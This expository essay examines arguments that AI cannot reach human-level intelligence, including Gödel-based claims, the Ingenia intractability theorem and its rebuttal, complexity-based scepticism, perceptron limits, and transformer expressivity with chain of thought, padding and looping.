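Arguments about intractability and learnability are easy to misread because the claim that a model "needs more data" can mean two different things. It can mean that the model needs ten times more text than anyone has collected, which is an ordinary shortage. It can also mean that the amount of text needed doubles with each small increase in the complexity of the situation, which would rule the approach out because no conceivable effort would be enough.

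Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about what a network can learn, including some that seem to be about what it can represent. This count depends partly on how he classifies claims. By default, he treats a claim that language models lack some mechanism as one about learning, and a claim that they cannot produce some output as one about representation. This convention is reasonable, given how much large networks can represent, but a different one would have produced a different count.

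Guerzhoy also found that even the arguments he could state precisely were far from proved. Some depend on facts about human thought that cognitive science has not established. Others rely on theorems about the hardest cases of a problem, which don't show whether the cases people care about are hard.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, precise enough for a machine to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, so G is true.

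The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in a 1961 article, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Suppose someone claims that a machine equals a human mathematician. The statements the machine can prove are the theorems of some formal system, so there is a statement G that it cannot prove. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning, sees that G is true, and so can do something the machine can't. The same reasoning applies to any other machine. According to *The limit of human intelligence*, the mathematician Stephen Smale mentioned Penrose's attempt when he made the limits of intelligence, artificial and human, the last of eighteen problems for the next century.

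The standard reply is that the mathematician has not shown that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be possible for a small system with familiar axioms. But a system that captured everything a good mathematician can prove would be enormous, and nobody could be sure that it contained no contradiction. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

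People may have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself, and nobody concludes from this that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers. Turing had already answered an earlier form of the argument in 1950, pointing out that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits, and that a person who outdoes one machine on one question has not outdone all machines at once.

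Even without these problems, the argument from Gödel's theorem would be a poor guide to how well a machine can perform. It compares a machine that never contradicts itself with a mathematician who never makes mistakes, and no such mathematician exists. The theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it doesn't stop a program from asserting a true statement that the system can't prove. A program that reasons informally, is sometimes wrong, and corrects itself when someone finds an error may match a human mathematician who does the same.

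As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allowed that human thought may be a computational process in some sense, though not one that a Turing machine could carry out. He did not conclude that the mind is beyond science, but his claim is still a capability denial about every digital computer. It requires evidence that brains do something no digital computer can do, and Gödel's theorem does not provide it.

### A proof about machine learning

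In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a proof that directly concerns machine learning. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a computation, and even a fast one, but they deny that anyone could find a program for it by learning from examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of people's behaviour in different situations, free of errors and bias. She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and a program that does what she wants is certain to exist. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is roughly this:

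> Given a size limit K and access to samples from a distribution D, find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n),
>
> Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random from B is one a person might show in s. δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d.

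These conditions are very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of ten in a given situation. A behaviour chosen at random then looks human 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and d is 2, Dr. Ingenia needs an algorithm that looks human 1.01 per cent of the time, and her method has to find one only once in 10,000 attempts.

To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which they admit is somewhat unnatural. Someone supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit, and promises that one of two things is true:

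- A fast program no longer than k predicts y from x correctly every time.
- No program that short predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to decide which case holds. If c is one half and n is 10,000, the term added to 1/2 is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so in the second case even the best short program does hardly better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling this case from the first, where a short program is perfect, is NP-hard despite the wide gap between them. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can solve NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved this.

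The proof then assumes that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning and uses it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour in that situation, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times and collect the programs it produces.
3. Test every program on new pairs and keep the most accurate one.
4. If that program is right clearly more than half the time, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

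If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find one that beats chance in at least one of its runs, and if none exists, it will find nothing. The procedure is therefore fast and nearly always right. But if the usual belief about NP-hard problems is correct, no fast procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance can exist, so Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

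They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad ability such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys" and expect them to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. In their view, anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They also reject the idea of building the abilities one at a time, because a fast way to build and join the parts would be a fast way to build the whole.

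This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the theorem's requirement, which is only that a system match human behaviour slightly better than chance. Writing is human behaviour, and language models nearly always continue a page of prose in a way that a person might, while a token chosen at random from tens of thousands rarely would. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that text is only a part of human behaviour and that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complicated. But for text of the lengths people use, trained models do far better than the theorem requires.

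### Which distribution the proof is about

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities), Guerzhoy (2024) traces the error to a change in the meaning of D. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance. If so, it could not be used to solve that problem, and there would be no contradiction.

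Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players move their bishops diagonally, and people seldom utter random strings of letters. The proof allows many distributions that have no such structure. In one of them, the "behaviour" could be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. No learning method would be expected to master this kind of behaviour, which no person exhibits.

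The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means being able to learn from any such distribution. In that case, it shows that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that because their conditions are ideal, the real task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways, but that requiring her method to work on distributions that have nothing to do with people may have made it harder.

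He also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that machines can learn. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image recognition, changes nothing in the mathematics. The same proof would therefore imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network to do it in 2012. A defender might answer that ImageNet has a limited size, whereas intractability is about how difficulty grows. Guerzhoy avoids this objection with a simpler example, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. This is easy to learn for pictures of any size, but the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

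Van Rooij and colleagues mistakenly treat the difficulty of the worst case as the difficulty of the actual one. For example, some logic puzzles consist entirely of clues such as "A is guilty or B is innocent". Such puzzles are NP-hard in general if each clue names three suspects, but a computer can solve them quickly if each names only two, however many clues there are. To show that a particular puzzle is hard, one therefore has to examine its clues, not just identify it as a logic puzzle. Van Rooij and colleagues have not done the equivalent for human behaviour.

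Any repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in leaning towards some solutions over others. No method does best on every possible problem, but a method whose bias suits a particular problem can do very well on it. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. That suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same in the corner as in the middle. The existing proof never mentions inductive bias, and Guerzhoy does not count this as an error. He argues that a search that would be hopeless for a method with no bias may be feasible for one with the right bias, so a proof about AGI has to show that no feasible method has such a bias.

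One possible repair is to note that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the outputs of some very hard functions, which may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough, because learning may become much easier if the training examples include the person's written steps, and the task may become artificial if they don't. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but that isn't an interesting limit on AI.

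Guerzhoy's objection to the proof leaves open whether a machine can learn human behaviour. He has not shown that the structure of human behaviour makes learning it feasible, and he accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable inductive bias. He takes no position on whether someone could repair the proof, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

A version of his paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. Van Rooij had earlier stressed that the proof covers only distributions from which a computer can sample quickly, as if that brought D closer to human behaviour. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows countless distributions that no group of people would produce. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, which the Association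 for Psychological Science (2026) lists among its journal articles, van Rooij and Guest repeat that learning human-level cognition is intractable but do not answer the objection about D.

### Complex systems and missing models

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible, because a computer can only run mathematical models and nobody can make an adequate model of human intelligence. The thesis comes from their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025).

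Landgrebe and Smith distinguish systems whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations from complex systems, which evolve, depend on context, constantly exchange energy with their surroundings and have no fixed set of possible states. They class both human beings and the society in which people talk to one another as complex systems. They accept that scientists can model parts of such systems for limited purposes, and they count language models as partial models, but they deny that anyone could model the behaviour of a whole system.

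Their main technical idea is ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one example of it for long enough gives the same average as looking at a great many examples at once. In symbols, for a quantity X that changes over time:

> lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X], as T grows without limit

The left side is the average of a single case over time, and the right side is the average over all possible cases. In a bottle of water at rest, one molecule followed for long enough would spend equal time in every part of the bottle, so averaging over its history gives the same result as averaging over all the molecules at one moment.

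A gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters shows how the two averages can differ. A player starts with £100 and tosses a coin, multiplying the money by 1.5 for heads and by 0.6 for tails. The average result of one toss is (£150 + £60)/2 = £105, a gain of 5 per cent. After two tosses the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent per toss (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 tosses the average over all players is about £13,150, nearly all of it due to a few extremely lucky players, while a player with fifty heads and fifty tails has about 52 pence.

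Machine learning relies on past examples. The usual mathematical guarantee that a trained system will do well on new examples assumes that they come from the same distribution as the past ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is not ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones, so this guarantee never applies.

But a model can succeed without a guarantee that it will. The gamble is not ergodic, yet a few lines of code simulate it perfectly, and simple arithmetic gives the typical player's losses. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not make a system impossible to model, so their argument has to rest on the other features of complex systems, for which they offer no comparable mathematics.

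Landgrebe and Smith insist that their claim is not about speed or hardware. If nobody has an adequate model, a faster computer has nothing better to run. Their claim is therefore a capability denial. When others argue that a computer could simulate a brain from the laws of physics, they reply that nobody could obtain the necessary equations and starting conditions, since a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They do not say that the simulation would be uncomputable if someone had them.

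Much of Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper criticizes the benchmarks on which language models score well, partly because test questions leak into training data. They concede that these flaws do not prove their thesis, which is that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A bad test shows only that the test failed to establish an ability. They do predict that better tests will support them, because models will not cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training material. Taken literally, this prediction is already false, since almost any long message a person types is a sequence that no one has written before, and language models routinely answer such messages sensibly. The prediction would be more plausible if it were about situations that differ from the training material in some deeper way, but then Landgrebe and Smith would have to say which differences count.

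### Whether matching people requires copying a brain

Rapaport (2023), replying to the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, observes that "we cannot model complex systems" can mean either that no known mathematics can model them or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but Rapaport finds evidence only for the first. They write, for instance, that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", which does not rule out types that nobody has discovered yet.

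Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem by assuming that one could and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction. To rule out new mathematics, they argue that it would take a discovery greater than the invention of calculus, and they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that people before calculus could not have imagined it either. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith still state this step as an opinion, writing that they "do not think" the human mind can create the mathematics required.

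Rapaport also questions their premise that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human brain in software. He uses "emulate" to mean reproducing how a system works in detail, and "simulate" to mean only producing the same results, which is what most AI researchers want to do. For example, if two programs sort the same list of names into the same order by different methods, one simulates the other without emulating it.

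Matching people does not require an exact model of a human brain. People match one another without having copies of one another's brains. Two translators can produce equally good versions of a novel even though they grew up in different countries, remember different things, and could not predict each other's next sentence. Rapaport also points out that there is no generic human brain to copy. Human ability covers a range, and a machine only has to perform within that range.

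In the book, Landgrebe and Smith give a second reason for demanding precision. They argue that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its results drift exponentially away from reality. This drift is a serious problem for prediction. A weather model with slightly wrong starting data can't usefully forecast a particular afternoon two months ahead, but it may still produce realistic weather, with storms that form and move as real storms do. Conversation is more like producing realistic weather than forecasting it, because a machine needs to give a good reply, not the exact reply a particular person would have given. It can also correct itself using the new information it receives at every turn. When a task does require predicting a particular person, such as guessing what an old friend will say, people are often wrong too.

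Rapaport makes the same point about driving. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would match them, even if some of its accidents were of a kind people avoid.

Rapaport did not think the methods of 2023 were enough. He suspected that statistical learning by neural networks would have to be combined with explicit reasoning about common sense, and he allowed that Landgrebe and Smith's argument might, at best, count against neural networks used alone. He compared them to someone who argues that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough, an argument that rules out ladders but not rockets.

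### What evolution has already done

Arguments that human-level language is intractable or unlearnable usually depend on P ≠ NP, the unproved belief that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. Guerzhoy argues that this assumption is a problem for sceptics who are also physicalists, who believe that everything about human beings is physical.

The Earth is a physical system that produced organisms that use language. Suppose that producing such organisms is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The unlikely event would not be a contradiction, since only the inhabitants of a planet where it had happened could discuss it. But Guerzhoy thinks it is easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. Only a minority of computer scientists share that doubt.

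A simpler way out is to give up the idea that producing language users is intractable. This weakens the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, who accept that human thought is a computation and locate the difficulty in finding the right program. Natural selection found one without solving Perfect-vs-Chance, because it operated in the actual world and didn't have to handle every mathematically possible distribution. The example is also relevant to Landgrebe and Smith, who describe themselves as strict materialists, because natural selection produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of a brain. Training a neural network is likewise a search for something that works, and the engineers who run it do not need equations for the finished product.

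However, evolution is a different problem from machine learning. It had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms that lived or died by what they did, while Dr. Ingenia has only recorded examples of behaviour. Intractability is also about how quickly the resources needed grow as a problem gets bigger, so a single success that used enormous resources does not rule it out. The existence of people shows that a physical process can produce language users with finite resources, but it gives no estimate of the resources a company would need to do so by training networks on text.

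## Theorems about particular architectures, and what more memory or more steps change

Narrower claims have been easier to prove, because showing that one kind of network cannot compute one precisely defined function doesn't require a definition of human-level intelligence. Several such proofs are beyond dispute, but people disagree about how widely they apply. Each proof covers a particular design with particular resources, and a small change to the design sometimes makes the proof irrelevant.

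### Why one threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. The simplest version is a single threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

Exclusive-or, or XOR, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. To compute it, a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

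| Inputs | Required output | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Since w₁ and w₂ each exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so the sum also exceeds t. The last row requires the opposite, so this design can never compute this function, even with more training data or more precise weights.

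Putting a hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output removes the limit. Two hidden units are enough:

- Unit A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means that at least one input is 1.
- Unit B outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means that both inputs are 1.
- The output unit gives 1 if A − B > 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a more powerful version of the perceptron. Its input is a picture made of n squares, each black or white. It has many detectors, each of which can compute any function of the squares it is connected to. A single threshold unit then weighs the detectors' outputs. A detector connected to every square could do any task alone, so Minsky and Papert asked how many squares a detector needs to be connected to.

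One task was parity, which means telling whether the number of black squares is odd. With two squares, this is XOR. Minsky and Papert proved that at least one detector has to be connected to all n squares. Rearranging the squares doesn't change how many are black, so the perceptron's weighted sum can be replaced by its average over all rearrangements. This average depends only on m, the number of black squares. If no detector uses more than k squares, the average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To give the right answers, it has to be above the threshold when m is odd and below it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree at most k can cross the threshold at most k times, so k must be at least n.

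They also studied connectedness, the task of telling whether the black squares in a picture form a single piece. If the detectors are limited to any fixed size, the task becomes impossible once the pictures are large enough. People find it hard too. Someone looking at a tightly wound spiral can't see at a glance whether it is one line or two, and has to trace it with a finger.

These theorems don't cover networks with hidden layers of threshold units. Such a network can compute the parity of n squares with n hidden units. The first unit outputs 1 if at least one square is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 if the number of black squares is odd and 0 if it is even.

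Minsky and Papert thought that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuitive judgement and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They had some reason for pessimism, because in 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train hidden layers. For a single threshold unit, a simple training rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist.

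Guerzhoy therefore finds two possible claims in their work. The first, that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions, is a theorem. The second, broader claim is that networks of this general kind, even with several layers, could not feasibly handle more complex functions at the sizes then available. This is a claim about intractability, and they had no proof of it.

### How the proofs became a verdict on neural networks

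Many people thought the theorems applied to neural networks in general. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, says that single-layer perceptrons provably cannot compute XOR, but that the popular belief was that neural networks in general cannot compute it. It calls this confusion the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI.

Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because researchers had known since 1943 that networks of several threshold units can compute any logical function, and anyone could check the solution to XOR in a minute. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that researchers came to read the proofs as showing that neural networks could make no further progress and had to be abandoned. Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of rule-based, symbolic AI,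 which was becoming an established field with its own funding system and hierarchy and needed to justify its position.

Olazaran argues that the proofs allowed more than one reading, since researchers revived neural networks in the late 1980s and then rewrote the official history, though the mathematics had not changed. But the revival is weaker evidence for a social explanation than it seems, because by then researchers also had a practical method for training hidden layers. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, Papert retells the standard history with some irony, as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

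### Lookup tables and rules

The size a system needs often depends on its method. A system could add numbers by storing every possible sum in a table. There are 10ᵏ strings of k digits, so a table for adding two of them needs 10ᵏ × 10ᵏ = 10²ᵏ entries. A system that carries, as children learn to do at school, needs only one step per column.

| Digits in each number | Entries in a table of all sums | Steps with carrying |
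|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10 |

Reading through 10²⁰ sums at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years. The carrying rule also uses a table, but it needs only 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1.

People who compare language models to n-gram models or call them "stochastic parrots" often imagine something like the large table. If that is how the models work, adding memory barely helps, because every extra digit makes the table a hundred times larger, and no collection of text could supply the entries. But if a model can learn the rule, a small network is sufficient, given enough examples to find it.

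Guerzhoy suspects that the table-like picture influenced a prediction in Bender and Koller's 2020 paper. They argued that neither GPT-2 nor any other language model trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums. This refutes the prediction but doesn't show that GPT-3 had learned a rule, because a table of a hundred entries would be enough for sums this small. Longer numbers make a better test. Even if the training text contained ten trillion different ten-digit sums, the chance that it included a randomly chosen one would be one in ten million, so a model that reliably gets such sums right is not looking them up.

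### What universal approximation guarantees

Optimists about neural networks sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin over the whole range. The hidden units can respond to their inputs in any continuous way that is not a polynomial.

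The theorem guarantees that a network exists but puts no limit on its size. The network might amount to a lookup table, with a few hidden units for each small region of the input. Dividing each of twenty inputs into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ regions.

The guarantee also covers only the chosen range. Many networks use units that output 0 for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged, so their graphs consist of straight segments. Such a network can match x² closely for x between 0 and 10, but its graph eventually becomes a straight line, so its error grows without limit as x increases.

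The theorem also does not imply that training on a feasible amount of data would find the right weights. Landgrebe and Smith add that it assumes a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that human behaviour provides one. They still accept that it shows representational capacity is not the limiting factor.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers representing all the tokens at once, combining information from different tokens. A model with 80 layers performs 80 such updates in sequence whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

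This limits what the model can do if it has to answer immediately. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights, so these circuits are closely related to multilayer perceptrons.

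*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual method of proof. For each operation in a transformer layer, one designs a small circuit of fixed depth that does the same thing. Joining these circuits across a fixed number of layers gives a larger circuit that also has fixed depth. The proof assumes that the model stores numbers with about log n bits of precision for an input of length n.

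TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but it probably excludes some tasks that people find simple. Suppose that five people sit in a row and someone reads out a list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. A listener can work out who ends up where by updating the order after each instruction. Most complexity theorists believe that this problem is outside TC⁰. They also believe this about deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, which resembles the connectedness problem that perceptrons could not solve. If they are right, no setting of the weights would let a fixed-depth transformer solve either problem in one pass for inputs of every length.

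This result is less certain than the one about XOR because it depends on an unproved belief. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore presents the theorem only as evidence that transformers cannot tell directly whether two points in a network are connected.

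The theorem is also not a claim that the architecture can never match people. It concerns inputs of unlimited length, and people can't report the seating order after a hundred rearrangements at a glance either, but work it out one instruction at a time.

### What written steps add

A model that writes a chain of thought runs once for every token it writes, and each run can use everything written so far. In the seating problem, the model can write down the new order after each instruction. Each run then has to find only the last order and the next instruction and combine them, which takes the same small number of layers every time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. The order after fifty instructions would otherwise be the product of a long series of operations, but once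 the model has written it down, the next run can read it.

Merrill and Sabharwal used the same idea to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves a head along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer never writes out the whole tape. To find the symbol under the head, it does the following:

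1. It adds up the recorded moves to find the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

With t written steps, a transformer can therefore do anything that a Turing machine can do in t steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce what the transformer does in roughly t² + n² steps. The number of written steps determines which problems the transformer can solve:

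| Written steps for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the seating problem |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

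In their 2023 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a chain of thought of log n steps adds a little power. Later work showed that a chain this short adds no power in this sense. For an input of a thousand tokens, log₂ n is about ten.

If the usual belief about TC⁰ is correct, models that answer immediately cannot solve the seating problem. A long enough chain of thought removes this limit without changing the network's design.

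However, the constructions use an idealized form of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, and a slightly altered way of rescaling the numbers between layers. They also show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this does not show that training will find those weights, although transformers cannot learn what they cannot represent.

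### More memory without more steps

Written steps give a model both working memory and time. To study the effect of memory alone, researchers add blank tokens to the input, which is called padding. The blanks provide space for intermediate results, but the model still runs only once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth transformers with enough padding can solve every problem in the class TC⁰ and no others.

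A designer can make a model repeat some of its layers, which adds steps without making it write anything. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that when the number of repetitions grows in proportion to log n, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, a class that allows circuits whose depth grows at the same rate. Repetitions that grow with higher powers of log n give further classes. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as expanding the workspace and repetition as adding sequential steps. A model that fails might therefore have plenty of memory but too few steps, so it is risky to blame a lack of memory without checking.

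A few more layers can let a model solve much larger problems. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives a method for deciding whether a route exists between two points. The model first records which points have a direct link. It then finds all pairs connected by a route of at most two links, then at most four, then eight, each time joining two known routes at a shared midpoint. For n points, this takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Each round uses two layers, and the rest of the work uses 18. A model with 32 layers can handle 128 points, and one with 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion.

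But the method also needs n³ blank tokens. That is about two million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points, which is far more than any computer could store. An 80-layer model would therefore reach its memory limit long before its limit on steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on a version of the seating problem, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. They measured how long a sequence each model could follow with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Doubling that length required about five more layers. Doubling the width of the layers, which gives the model more numbers to work with at each token, extended the length by only about seven rearrangements. These results largely matched the theory.

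Most of these theorems assume numerical precision that grows with the length of the input, while real models typically store their numbers in 16 bits or fewer. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved that transformers with realistic attention and low precision can also simulate Turing machines, if the transformers' depth and width grow slowly with the length of the computation. They also studied models that periodically write a summary and continue from it alone. The amount of text such a model must keep in context depends on how much memory the simulated machine uses rather than how many steps it takes.

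They tested this by training small transformers to solve Sudokus by systematic trial and error. The models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the whole chain of thought failed once it became too long. Making those models larger helped, but raising their precision from 16 to 32 bits had almost no effect. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that the theory can still overestimate what transformers will learn in training, because they are hard to train on some tasks that, according to the proofs, they can represent.

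### The argument that every model must make mistakes

A different kind of theorem applies to language models of any design, however much memory or time they have. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that every model must sometimes hallucinate, which it defines as giving an answer that differs from the correct one. The paper uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

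Suppose that a computer can list all the models of some kind, and number the possible questions too. For simplicity, let every answer be yes or no. The correct answers are then defined by going down the diagonal of the table and reversing each entry:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
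| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on down the list. The list includes larger and better-trained models, so they too make at least one mistake each.

Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model can be made to fail on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof contains a slip. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model gets only one question, as in the first construction. Assigning the questions to models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on repairs the proof, because every model then gets infinitely many questions.

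The theorem is correct, but it shows less than the word "hallucinate" suggests. Its "correct answers" are defined to differ from the answers the listed models give, and are not facts about history or medicine. Another program can easily compute them by finding the model with the same number as the question, running it and reversing its answer. That program gets every question right, so it cannot be on the list. The argument shows that no such list contains a perfect model for every possible set of correct answers. It gives no reason to expect mistakes on the questions people ask, and no estimate of how often mistakes will occur.

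Mohsin and colleagues have a stronger argument based on the halting problem, where the correct answers don't depend on any list of models. Suppose a model always answers yes or no when asked whether a program will eventually stop, and is wrong about only finitely many programs. A finite table could correct those errors, and the corrected model would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Any model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

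This argument works only if the model always gives an answer. A cautious system could run a program for a million steps, report that the program stops if it has stopped by then, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but would never give a false answer. Mohsin and colleagues respond that refusing to answer reveals incompleteness, which is true, but saying "I don't know" is not a hallucination.

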